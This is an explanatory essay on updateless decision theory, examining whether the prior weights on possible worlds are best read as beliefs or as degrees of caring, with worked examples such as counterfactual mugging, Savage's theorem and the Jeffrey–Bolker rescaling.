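# Probability as a Measure of Caring in Updateless Decision Theory

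## Priors, policies and the updateless agent

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a plan for what it would do after each observation it might make. It compares plans using weights on possible worlds, and it doesn't change those weights when it learns something new. Wei Dai proposed the first version in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) on LessWrong, the internet forum where most of the early discussion took place. Decision theorists usually interpret such weights as degrees of belief, but Dai soon came to lean towards interpreting them as measures of how much the agent cares about each world (*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, 2009). Judging that interpretation requires understanding what the weights do in the theory, which takes a few terms to explain.

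A world is a complete possible history of everything that happens from start to finish. That history may or may not be real. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of somebody planning a long walk. It rains in some histories and stays dry in others, and since nothing else matters to the walker, the example needs only two worlds, rain and dry.

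A prior is the set of weights that an agent puts on worlds before it has observed anything. The weights add up to one, so the walker's might be 0.6 on rain and 0.4 on dry. A credence is a degree of belief that something is true, so a walker who is 60 per cent confident of rain has a credence of 0.6 in rain. A prior's weights are numbers used in a calculation, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether they are also credences. Most writing treats them as credences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a prior as the credences a person has before the new evidence comes in. The encyclopedia also notes that the calculation works just as well with objective chances.

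Utility measures how good an outcome is within a world. The walker assigns 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over all worlds, of each world's weight times the utility of the act's outcome in that world. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

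When an agent learns something, it ordinarily updates its weights, which is also called conditioning. It sets the weight of every world that the observation rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining weights by a common factor, which preserves their proportions and makes them add up to one again. For example, someone who rolls a fair die under a cup starts with a weight of 1/6 on each face. When she hears that the number is even, she lowers the weights of 1, 3 and 5 to zero and raises those of 2, 4 and 6 to 1/3 each.

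A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is blue" is a policy. So is taking the umbrella whatever the sky looks like.

### The updateless rule

Write c(w) for the weight that the prior gives to world w, and u(w, π) for the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. For every available policy the updateless agent works out

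V(π) = Σ_w c(w) · u(w, π)

where the sum runs over all worlds, and it adopts the policy with the highest V. When an observation arrives, the agent looks up the act that this policy assigns to it, and performs that act. It fixes c before any observation and never revises it.

An updating agent also maximizes a weighted sum, but it waits for the observation, replaces c with the updated weights, and then chooses among the acts open to it at that moment rather than among whole policies. These differences matter mainly when the outcome in a world depends on more than what the agent does in that world. This can happen because u takes the whole policy as its second argument, so the outcome may depend on what the agent would have done after an observation it never makes in that world. The dispute is over situations with this kind of dependence. Most situations have none, and Dai holds that updating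 is a good approximation to the updateless rule in those.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anybody would do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. It had decided to ask you for $100 if the coin fell tails. If the coin fell heads, it would give you $10,000, provided that you would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin fell tails. You had not heard of the game until now, you will never meet Omega again, and paying will change nothing else. Do you pay the $100?

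There are two worlds, each with a weight of 0.5, and only one observation that calls for a decision, namely Omega's request. That leaves two policies. If dollars stand in for utilities, the sums are these:

| Policy | Tails world (weight 0.5) | Heads world (weight 0.5) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The updateless agent pays. An agent that updates on the request assigns probability zero to the heads world and one to the tails world, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses. Both agents know the rules of the game and how the coin fell. They disagree only about whether to keep counting the heads world when they calculate expected utility.

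The updating agent refuses to pay after the coin toss, but it would have chosen to pay beforehand. Before the toss it gives each outcome equal weight, calculates an expected gain of $4,950 from paying, and would gladly commit itself to doing so. Nesov describes how it might commit, by signing a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it refuses, which makes refusing more expensive than paying. He designs the puzzle to rule this out, since you learn of the game only after the coin has landed. The two best-known theories of choice are evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they indicate about the outcome, and causal decision theory, which ranks them by what they bring about. They disagree about many other puzzles, but according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of either theory refuse when Omega asks in this one, although beforehand they would have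 seen the value of agreeing.

One reader of Nesov's post objected to paying because the coin had already put him on the losing side and paying now could not raise his chance of getting anything. This is true, and defenders of paying can accept it. The usual reply in the same discussion was to imagine that the coin had landed the other way and Omega came to apologize: it would have given you $10,000, but it worked out that you would have refused to pay. You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays. This reply seems right, and it shows that the disposition to pay is worth having before the toss. But the two sides disagree about whether it is rational to act on that disposition after seeing the coin land tails, and the reply doesn't settle that.

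Academic philosophers have had a version of the same argument. In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described cases in which agents who follow standard decision theory and cannot bind themselves reach disaster one choice at a time. They still defended the standard theory, arguing that a rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only because agents cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham argued that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that philosophers should reject it. He proposed cohesive decision theory, in which the agent follows the plan that does best according to its initial credences. This is very close to the updateless rule, except that Meacham's weights are credences from the start.

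An advantage of the updateless agent is that it never needs the contract. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a small theorem about this in *Understanding Trust*. If payoffs depend only on an agent's outward behaviour, and not on how it arrives at that behaviour, then an agent that picks its whole policy by the prior never strictly prefers a policy on which it modifies itself. They acknowledge that the result is easy to prove. The agent selects all its acts in one calculation, so it has no later self for the earlier one to distrust.

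Whether an updateless agent should pay Omega also depends on what else its prior contains. A commenter under Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being as honest as Omega that gives $10,000, without asking anything, to anybody who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the prior gives weight p to No-mega's visit and 1 − p to Omega's game. Paying Omega is then worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once Omega appears, but an updateless agent still gives No-mega its original weight, and its policy toward Omega determines what No-mega pays. If its prior were split evenly between the two beings, it would refuse to pay Omega even after meeting Omega. The decision rule alone therefore doesn't determine whether to pay; the answer also depends heavily on the prior, which no observation will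 ever correct.

### From one act to a whole policy

Nesov posted his puzzle on 19 March 2009 and Dai his theory on 13 August, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*; the name "updateless" came later. Dai thinks of worlds as computer programs, some of which call the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine. By choosing what the procedure returns, the agent determines how they all run. In general, its preferences are a utility function over the joint histories of all the programs. Dai writes that if what the agent wants in one program is independent of what happens in the others, a probability distribution over programs and a utility function for each program are enough to represent its preferences. The formula for V belongs to this special case. Dai thus introduces the probabilities as part of a description of what the agent prefers.

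Dai works through the mugging with the faces of the coin swapped and with $100 already in the agent's account. Paying then gives 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, refusing gives $100 in either world, and the difference is again $4,950. The agent has to examine Omega's prediction program and estimate how much paying raises the chance that Omega predicts payment. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point added to that chance is worth $50, so paying is the better policy if it raises the chance by more than one point.

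Dai states explicitly that the agent doesn't need to set any program's probability to zero and rescale. The agent can leave a program out of the comparison if that program never calls the agent with the observation it has just made and the agent's answer doesn't affect the program in any other way. This saves work, since the program would have added the same amount to both sides. The heads world in the mugging has to stay in the comparison because what happens there depends on Omega's prediction of the agent's answer.

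The August 2009 theory fell short of the rule stated above in one respect. It chose a single act for the current observation and treated the agent's other choices as something to estimate. Demski and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. An agent must press a red or green button in each of two rounds. It knows which round it is in, but its memory of the first press is wiped before the second. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks it more than two-thirds likely that it presses red in the other round, red has the higher expected payoff in this one, so it can end up with $5 only because it expected to press red. An agent that compares whole policies chooses among four, worth $10, $5, $0 and $0, and presses green both times.

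Dai made this correction in February 2010. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states both versions formally. In the revised version, the agent first computes the best mapping from inputs to outputs without using any input. Only then does it read its input and return the output that the mapping assigns.

### The weight on the heads world

The agent about to hand Omega $100 has seen that the coin fell tails and doesn't doubt it. It would take a simple side bet on tails at almost any odds. Yet in the expected-value calculation that leads it to pay, the heads world still has a weight of exactly one half.

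*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), posted four months after Nesov's puzzle, asked where readers who would pay got the 0.5s in their calculation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says that the two worlds have equal weight by assumption, and that learning which one you are in changes nothing because the theory is updateless. This describes the rule correctly but doesn't explain where the weight comes from.

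The half was the agent's credence before the toss, but the agent has since given up that opinion, and it is odd to pay $100 because of an opinion one no longer holds. Nesov added a postscript to block another reading, on which the half describes something in the world, such as another quantum branch where the coin fell heads and somebody is $10,000 richer. The postscript stipulates that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in the overwhelming share of quantum branches, so that Omega considers paying out in practically none of them. The agent knows all this and still pays, because its calculation gives half the weight to a world it is certain it does not live in. This leaves open what the half measures.

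## Four readings of the weights on possible worlds

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai lists four things the weights might measure. On the one-world reading, which is the most familiar, only one possible world is real, and the weights are the agent's beliefs about which one it is. On the location reading, all possible worlds are real, and the weights are the agent's beliefs about which one it is in. On the reality-fluid reading, some worlds are more real than others, and the weight on a world is how real it is. On the concern reading, all possible worlds are real, and the weight on a world is how much the agent cares about it.

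The weights can be read as degrees of concern because the updateless rule uses them only to multiply utilities, and degrees of concern can do this as well as degrees of belief. On this reading, the agent that pays Omega cares equally about the heads world and the tails world, even when it is quite sure that the coin fell tails.

Dai objects to every reading, and he has three objections to the one-world reading. It seems arbitrary which world is real. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so we would have to be very lucky to be alive. And we know nothing about whatever process made one world real, so we have no basis for choosing the weights. The first two objections don't seem very serious, since many people think the world could have been different and that there is no deeper reason why it isn't. The third is harder to dismiss, because it applies to any belief someone holds before observing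 anything.

The location reading removes the lucky draw. But an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another. This suggests giving every world the same weight, which may be impossible if there are infinitely many worlds. Suppose there is one world for each whole number. If each has the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each has zero weight, the total is zero, so the total is never one. Some of Dai's readers suggested treating the worlds as points on a line from 0 to 1, where weight can be spread evenly. The result then depends on how the points are labeled. An even spread gives half the weight to the worlds with labels below 1/2. If we replace every label with its square, those same worlds have labels below 1/4, and an even spread over the new labels gives them only a quarter of the weight.

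A LessWrong post called *PSA* (2026) proposes to do without weights and instead add up everything that happens in all possible worlds. It uses number systems in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, an idea taken from the philosopher Toby Ord's work on infinite values. The author admits that such a sum can depend on the order of the worlds. Someone therefore has to choose an order and justify it, just as they would have to justify a choice of weights.

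The reality-fluid reading doesn't require equal weights, but it seems arbitrary that some worlds should be more real than others, and we have no information about what made them so. It is also unclear what "more real" means. In a comment under his post, Dai offers a picture that might help, in which reality consists of infinitely many computers, each running on a random string of bits. One string in 1,024 starts with a given 10-bit program, and about one in a million starts with a given 20-bit program, so the worlds that short programs generate run more often. This gives "more real" a meaning, but it isn't evidence that reality is like that.

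### The argument from arbitrariness

Which worlds an agent cares about seems arbitrary too. Dai thinks that this may be less of a problem, because people may have arbitrary values. Spelled out, his argument for the concern reading goes like this:

1. An agent sets its weights before it observes anything, so if they are beliefs, they ought to express total ignorance.
2. Any set of weights contains some information that no observation supplied.
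3. A belief with such information in it, or a claim about how real each world is, needs a justification that nobody can give.
4. Values don't need a justification of this kind.
5. So the weights fit best among the agent's values.

Dai supports step 2 with the universal prior, which treats each world as the output of a computer program and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and there are many universal Turing machines, idealized computers that can run any program. Anyone can work out from the prior which machine the agent used, but nothing the agent observed gave it a reason to use that one.

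The choice of machine can change a world's weight enormously. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi points out that on some convoluted machine there is a very short program for the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room right now. If an ordinary machine needs 30 more bits for that program, the weights on the two machines differ by a factor of about a billion. Defenders of the universal prior reply that the weights on any two machines differ by at most a constant factor, which enough evidence will overcome. Matolcsi answers that he has to decide whether to go next door using the evidence he has now. He also asks why every world should be the output of a program. Suppose that aliens who had always been honest with us said they owned a device that could tell whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. An agent with the universal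 prior would have to assign zero probability to their claim.

People may not start from ignorance, since evolution has built useful information into their genes. Dai replies that we can trust this information only to the extent that evolution worked like updating, which requires its own prior. We would then still have to explain where the weights in that prior came from.

Step 3 is easier to resist. Subjective Bayesians hold that any consistent prior is a permissible set of beliefs, so they don't think a prior needs the missing justification. Matolcsi finds this hard to accept. If somebody tells him there is a 50 per cent chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, he thinks that person is wrong in some important sense, not just different in the way that people who prefer vanilla to chocolate are different. But this intuition is equally awkward for the concern reading, on which an agent that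 devotes half its concern to worlds with Bigfoot in the next room has unusual values but makes no mistake. The argument from arbitrariness replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an equally arbitrary choice of values, which people are more willing to accept.

How willing they are depends on step 4. A reader asked Dai whether people could then pick any preferences they liked. Dai answered that preferences are not completely arbitrary, and that moral philosophers have arguments about what to prefer, though these are much weaker than the arguments about rationality. On the concern reading, choosing a prior therefore becomes a question for moral philosophy, as choosing a utility function already is. Dai worried that this might not be an improvement, because it adds another hard problem to those that people classify as "values", where nobody may ever solve it.

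He wrote only that these considerations led him to "lean toward" the concern reading. He also leaned that way because this reading fits well with the view that updating is only an approximation to the updateless rule. In the comment about the random computers, he called this reading a sort of fallback in case no amount of philosophy or other investigation could reveal which worlds are more real. In February 2014 he said his basic position was the same, but in the later post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track.

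### What a caring weight is

A caring weight is the share of an agent's total concern that goes to a world. The weights are never negative and add up to one. They determine how the agent trades utility in one world against utility in another. Suppose an agent measures utility on the same scale everywhere and has a caring weight of 0.8 on world A and 0.2 on world B. It will accept a loss of up to four units in B for a gain of one unit in A, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. The same definition works for branches of a quantum world and for places within a world. The philosopher Hilary Greaves calls such weights on branches a "caring measure".

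The everyday word "care" makes it easy to confuse a caring weight with utility. One of Dai's readers found the concern reading bizarre because somebody who cares about living until tomorrow doesn't assign zero probability to dying tonight. If she did, she would step in front of buses. The reader is right about how people use the word, but this person cares about an outcome. Her utility function gives her death a very low value in any world where it happens. Her caring weights determine how much those worlds count when she decides whether to look before crossing the road, and she would stop looking only if she gave them zero weight.

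Partiality to particular people also belongs in the utility function. A father who cares more about his son than about strangers assigns more utility to his son's wellbeing, and he can do so in every world. If he doubles the caring weight on one world relative to the others, everybody in that world, including the strangers, matters twice as much to him as before. The weight also doesn't include how much he can do for a world, since he may care a great deal about a world that none of his policies affects.

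Reality fluid, if it existed, would be a property of worlds, so two agents who disagreed about how much of it a world has could not both be right. Caring weights are properties of agents, and two agents can weight worlds differently while agreeing on every fact. An agent might even believe in reality fluid and not care about worlds in proportion to it.

### Whether some worlds are more real

*PSA* says that believers in something like reality fluid include the physicist Max Tegmark, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the supporters of UDASSA, a proposal that gives more weight to worlds and places with shorter descriptions. Matolcsi rejects it in his series of posts ending with *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026).

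One of his arguments is that nothing could be evidence for how reality fluid is distributed. If the other side of his room had very little of it, he would notice nothing when he walked over there. At most he could reason that the moment he is living through probably has a lot of it, but he doesn't think he should use even that single data point. Somebody living in a moment with little reality fluid might influence later moments that have plenty, and would make bad decisions if they assumed their own moment had a lot. He might also be in a simulation. Most of the reality fluid could be in worlds with seven dimensions of space, where a powerful civilization simulates three-dimensional worlds. Finding himself in three dimensions would then be better evidence of what interests the simulators than of what is most real.

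These examples show that the evidence would be weak and hard to interpret, but Matolcsi wants a stronger conclusion. His worry about the person in the less real moment is about which policy would have the best results. A believer in reality fluid can agree that people should not act on the inference in such a case and still think it is sound.

Matolcsi also argues that an agent would still have to decide whether to care about worlds in proportion to their reality fluid. He imagines someone who cares only about worlds with a teapot floating in the asteroid belt. He would think this silly and recommend some reflection, but if the person still disagreed afterwards, he would have no way to prove them wrong. If people have to choose their own weights anyway, he sees no reason to keep the idea of reality fluid.

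Long before his list of four readings, Dai (2001) made a similar argument in *relevance of the real measure*, a message to a mailing list about multiverse theories. He asked readers to imagine two universes that are identical until an experiment. The result will be "a" in universe A, which has a measure of 0.9, and "b" in universe B, which has a measure of 0.1. Before the experiment, you can bet $10 at even odds on "a". Weighted by measure, the bet is worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8, so the standard answer is to take it. But somebody who cares only about universe B would turn it down, and Dai could not see what mistake they would be making. Measure affects a decision only if the agent's utility function includes it.

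The best realist reply is probably the cryptographer Hal Finney's. He argued that measure determines what we are likely to experience, so it is more than a label on a universe. If parts of several universes match your present state of mind, your chance of experiencing what happens next in one of them is proportional to its measure. Without this link, a multiverse theory would predict nothing. Finney also pointed out that Dai's story applies to ordinary chance in a single world. If one outcome has a 90 per cent chance, somebody might care only about what happens in the other 10 per cent and bet accordingly. Finney allowed that this person would be rational in a certain sense, but said they would usually regret it. His comparison also works against Matolcsi's teapot. Somebody could choose to ignore chances, but we don't conclude from this that there are none, and it is hard to see why reality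 fluid should be different.

Dai thought a multiverse was different from a single world, where people who bet on unlikely outcomes tend not to survive. In a multiverse, someone who cares about universe B does very well in B, while those who care about universe A do well in A, so neither has an advantage that the other must recognize. Finney granted some symmetry but said that each of us is more likely to encounter the worlds of high measure, "because that is what measure means". He suggested picturing measure as repetition. If a computer runs one simulated world nine times as often as another, the simulated inhabitants are plausibly more likely to find themselves in that one. Dai answered that the inhabitants would notice no difference, and that it wasn't obvious why they should care nine times as much about a world because it had run nine times as often. People also care about things they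 will never experience, for example when they write wills.

Neither refutes the other. Dai is persuasive about what people may care about, but Finney was mainly asking why we should expect to see one thing rather than another, and an account of caring doesn't obviously answer that. But Finney's own answer comes from the definition of measure, and he gives no independent reason to think that the worlds have any property that fits it.

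### A modest version and a strong one

"The weights measure concern" can be a claim about how to interpret a decision rule or a claim about what exists. The first, more modest claim is that an updateless agent's weights can be read as degrees of concern, and that the rule makes good sense when they are read this way. This is compatible with any view about which worlds are real. In 2001 Dai noted that even if you knew that only universe A was real, you could still care more about what happens in universe B, as an abstract possibility. The second, stronger claim is that there is no further fact about which world is actual, or about which worlds are more real, so the weights can't be beliefs about such a fact.

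Dai proposed the strong version in December 2001: all possible universes exist, no objective measure exists, and each person's measure is a subjective choice about how much to care. In 2009, the concern reading on his list still included the claim that all possible worlds are real, but he only leaned toward that reading. His argument from arbitrariness doesn't establish that all possible worlds are real. If nobody can justify a belief about which world is real before observing anything, it may be wise to treat the weights as something other than belief, but there could still be a fact, which nobody could then know, about which world is real.

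Scott Garrabrant holds the strong version because he doubts that existence means anything beyond what an observer can point to in their own universe. He says he just prefers simple worlds to complicated ones. Matolcsi also denies that some worlds are more real than others. In his framework, Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care (OSAC), how much he cares about each world is part of morality, which he regards as subjective. He expects to work this out the same way he works out the rest of his values, and hopes to leave most of that work until he is wiser.

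Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday purposes. He takes a 10 per cent chance of rain to mean that he would be indifferent between a happy planet appearing far away if it rains and one appearing if a random number generator produces a one-in-ten result. The planet has to be far away because the value of a closer prize, such as money, might depend on the event he is betting on. He finds that the method breaks down when he asks how likely it is that he is living in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. For questions like that, he prefers to ask what action is at stake.

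*PSA* objects that probabilities, or existence itself, should not depend entirely on anybody's preferences. This objection and the related charge of licensing wishful thinking are both serious for the strong version. Someone who accepts only the modest version can agree that the coin fell tails regardless of what anybody wants, and can keep ordinary beliefs about coins, while using weights of one half to decide whether to pay Omega.

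## Why choices alone cannot separate probability from value

An updateless agent's choices depend on its weights on worlds and its utilities for outcomes only through their products. We can infer from its choices how much an outcome in some world counts in its decisions, but not how much of this comes from the weight and how much from the utility. People can therefore read the weights as beliefs or as degrees of concern without disagreeing about anything the agent will do.

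Suppose taking an umbrella is worth 10 units more to Ann than leaving it at home if it rains, and 4 units less if it stays dry. She puts a weight of 0.5 on each world, so the umbrella is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 to her, and she takes it. Beth puts a weight of 0.8 on rain and 0.2 on dry, and the umbrella gains her 6.25 if it rains and loses her 10 if it stays dry. It is worth 0.8 × 6.25 − 0.2 × 10 = 3 to her as well. If all of Beth's utilities are Ann's multiplied by 0.625 in the rain world and by 2.5 in the dry world, the two will agree about every choice they face, even though we would naturally describe Beth as more confident of rain and less bothered by it.

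This works for any number of worlds. Take an agent with weights p and utilities u, and pick any other weights q that are positive wherever p is. Define new utilities by

v(w, π) = u(w, π) · p(w) / q(w)

Then q(w) · v(w, π) equals p(w) · u(w, π) in every world, so the weighted sum for every policy stays the same, and so does the ranking of policies. (The rescaling presupposes that value adds up across worlds, and it is simplest if nobody's preferences in one world concern what happens in another.)

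The agent that pays Omega $100 after the coin falls tails gave each world a weight of one half. If we instead gave it a weight of 0.99 on tails and 0.01 on heads, and made a dollar in the heads world worth 99 times as much as a dollar in the tails world, it would still pay. A larger utility can make up for any reduction in the weight on heads except a reduction to zero, because zero times any utility is zero. We can therefore infer from the agent's choice to pay that it gives the heads world some weight, but the figure of one half depends on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same in both worlds.

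A reader of *Probability is Real, and Value is Complex* (Demski, 2018) pointed out that traders use a rescaling like this. Investors usually value an extra dollar more in a crash than in a boom. When traders price derivatives, they can instead treat all dollars alike and give crashes more weight than their actual probability. They call this weighting a risk-neutral measure.

### How Savage gets a unique probability

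The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent's preferences determine its probabilities uniquely, which seems to contradict the claim that choices alone cannot separate probability from value. In his theory, an agent ranks acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If the ranking satisfies his axioms, there is exactly one probability function p, together with a utility function u, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

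The theorem and the rescaling are compatible because Savage considers only utility functions that assign a consequence the same value in every state. If u assigns $50 the same value in rain and in dry weather, v doesn't, unless p and q are equal. So once we require utilities to be the same in every state, only p is left. The economist Edi Karni calls this requirement a convention. The axioms don't imply it, and no choice could refute it (Karni 2008, *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*). Even if a probability function describes people's beliefs perfectly, we can't tell from their choices whether Savage's p is that function. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane made the same criticism in 1990. Baccelli (2021) notes in *Expected Utility in 3D* that we could even assign the same uniform prior to every agent that satisfies Savage's axioms, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to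 their utilities.

The convention can give the wrong answer. The economist Robert Aumann sketched an example in a letter to Savage, and *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) develops several versions of it. Mr. Smith's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. In one version, he will enjoy everything half as much if she dies, including money. He therefore prefers a bet that pays if she lives to an equal bet that pays if she dies. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but anyone using Savage's method would conclude that he gives her a two-thirds chance of survival. In another version, he would be so devastated by her death that money would no longer matter to him. He then refuses to give up a cent for a bet on her death, just as he would if he thought her death were impossible, so Savage's method assigns it a probability of zero.

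Choices can reveal some ways in which utility depends on the state. Suppose that Mr. Smith would become more cautious about money if his wife died, so that the utility of x dollars is x if she lives and the square root of x if she dies. He can bet on her death, which has a 50 per cent chance, or on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, he prefers to bet on the unlikely event, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × 10. With a prize of $9, he prefers to bet on her death, since 0.5 × 3 is more than 0.1 × 9. This violates Savage's axioms, under which the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event looks more likely. The axioms exclude this version of Mr. Smith, but they can't exclude the one who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died.

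Savage answered by describing the consequences more fully. Mr. Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and he can value these differently. But Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every assignment of consequences to states, including an act that gives Mr. Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but wrote, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

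### Ways to recover the beliefs

Economists have since found several ways to learn more about Mr. Smith. Karni and David Schmeidler would ask him to compare lotteries over complete outcomes, such as an 80 per cent chance of "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and a 20 per cent chance of "$50 and the operation has failed". Since the lottery specifies the probabilities, his answers reveal only his utilities. We can then divide these out of his ordinary bets to find his beliefs. But nobody can actually offer him these lotteries, because his wife's chances are already fixed. Baccelli accepts this limitation and concludes that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. The probabilities we find may also depend on the method. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, found that a version of this approach can give different probabilities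 from the standard ones even when the agent's preferences show no dependence on the state.

Tsakas proposes a method that uses only ordinary bets. A woman's husband is paralyzed, and she would value money more if he recovered, so her bets on his recovery are a misleading guide to how likely she thinks it is. He has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which one he got, so bets on the drug can reveal her beliefs about it under each outcome. Suppose she gives an 80 per cent chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40 per cent chance if he doesn't. These figures fit the known 50 per cent only if her overall probability of recovery is 0.25, because 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability of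 the placebo, gives a 10 per cent chance of recovery on the placebo, which is the chance of recovery she gave him before anyone mentioned the drug.

The calculation depends on assumptions that her choices can't test. She must have no stake in the drug apart from her husband's health, she must regard the placebo as uninformative, and she must accept the announced 50 per cent as her own probability. Tsakas defends these assumptions as much easier to believe than the assumption that she doesn't care about his health. This is reasonable for a clinical trial, but it is harder to see how to apply the method to a prior over all possible worlds, since nobody has announced any odds before the agent's first observation. Even if somebody had, a supporter of the concern reading could ask why those odds should be beliefs rather than degrees of concern.

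Karni's own solution allows agents to affect the probabilities of events, for instance by dieting to reduce the risk of a heart attack. He identifies bets whose payoffs exactly compensate for good or bad health from how people's choices of action vary with what they have observed. These bets provide the common scale of utility that Savage had to assume. But the method requires actions that change probabilities. An updateless agent's policy changes what happens within worlds but not their weights c(w), so Karni's method does not apply.

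### The Jeffrey–Bolker theory

Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a theory that doesn't need Savage's impossible acts. Agents rank propositions, including propositions about what they will do. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, gives the central rule: if A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely each is given that one of them is true. Here too, the preferences usually fit many combinations of probability and utility, but converting one combination into another takes a different transformation from the rescaling above.

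Demski illustrates this by drawing each proposition as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability P and whose vertical length is P times its utility V, so the arrow's slope is V. Adding the arrows of two incompatible propositions gives the arrow for their disjunction. Turning all the arrows by the same angle preserves these sums, and it also preserves the order of the slopes as long as no probability becomes zero or negative.

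His example has two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller also assigns equal probabilities to taking either path. Turning the arrows by 30 degrees, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to one, gives these figures:

| World and path | Probability before | Utility before | Probability after | Utility after |
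|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, left path | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right World, right path | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

Before the turn, going left has an expected utility of 0.25 and going right −0.25. Afterwards the figures are about 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. The path used to carry no information about the world, but now going left lowers the probability of Left World to about 25 per cent, and going right raises it to about 69 per cent. Demski accepts this as a counterintuitive consequence of the theory. Most people would say that the original description is the right one, but to justify this they would have to appeal to something besides the traveller's preferences.

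In *Notes to Decision Theory*, Steele and Stefánsson (2025) cite a theorem that two probability functions on an infinite domain of this kind must be identical if they put all propositions in the same order. So if the preferences allow two different functions, the functions must rank at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood. The probabilities are unique, however, if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Turning the arrows multiplies each probability by a factor that rises or falls steadily with utility, and without those limits the factor would be negative for some propositions.

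One of Demski's readers preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes and start with rules for consistent belief, then add utilities later. Probability then has a meaning before anybody makes a choice. This approach avoids the problem by using more than preferences, so it doesn't show that preferences alone are enough to separate probability from value.

### Complete class theorems

Weights might also come from the idea that an agent shouldn't pass up an improvement that has no downside. A policy is admissible if no other policy does better in some world without doing worse in another. *Complete Class* (Demski, 2018) presents a theorem for cases with finitely many worlds, observations and acts, where the agent may choose between policies at random. Under these conditions, every admissible policy maximizes a weighted sum of utilities for some set of weights. Conversely, any policy that maximizes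 such a sum with positive weights on all worlds is admissible.

Demski's example has two worlds and three acts, with utilities (2, 2), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Neither of the last two acts is better than (2, 2) in both worlds. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them expects a utility of 5.5 in each world, so (2, 2) isn't admissible, and no weights would make it the best choice. In the general proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different worlds, and mixing policies fills in the space between the points. If a policy is admissible, a flat surface through its point separates everything the agent can achieve from everything that would be an improvement, and the tilt of this surface gives the weights.

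The weights need not be unique even if we know the utilities. An agent that chooses (10, 1) could have any weight from 0.5 to 1 on the first world. In counterfactual mugging, both paying and refusing are admissible, because paying does better in the heads world and refusing does better in the tails world. Paying maximizes the weighted sum if the weight on heads is at least 1/101, and refusing does if the weight is at most 1/101. The theorem therefore gives the updating agent no reason to pay Omega.

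*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) criticizes complete class arguments for assuming that agents have utility functions. Demski sketches a way to construct the utilities from how an agent ranks gambles within each world. But such a ranking leaves the unit of utility in that world arbitrary, so the weights and utilities can still be rescaled. If we halve the unit, we must also halve the world's weight to describe the same policy.

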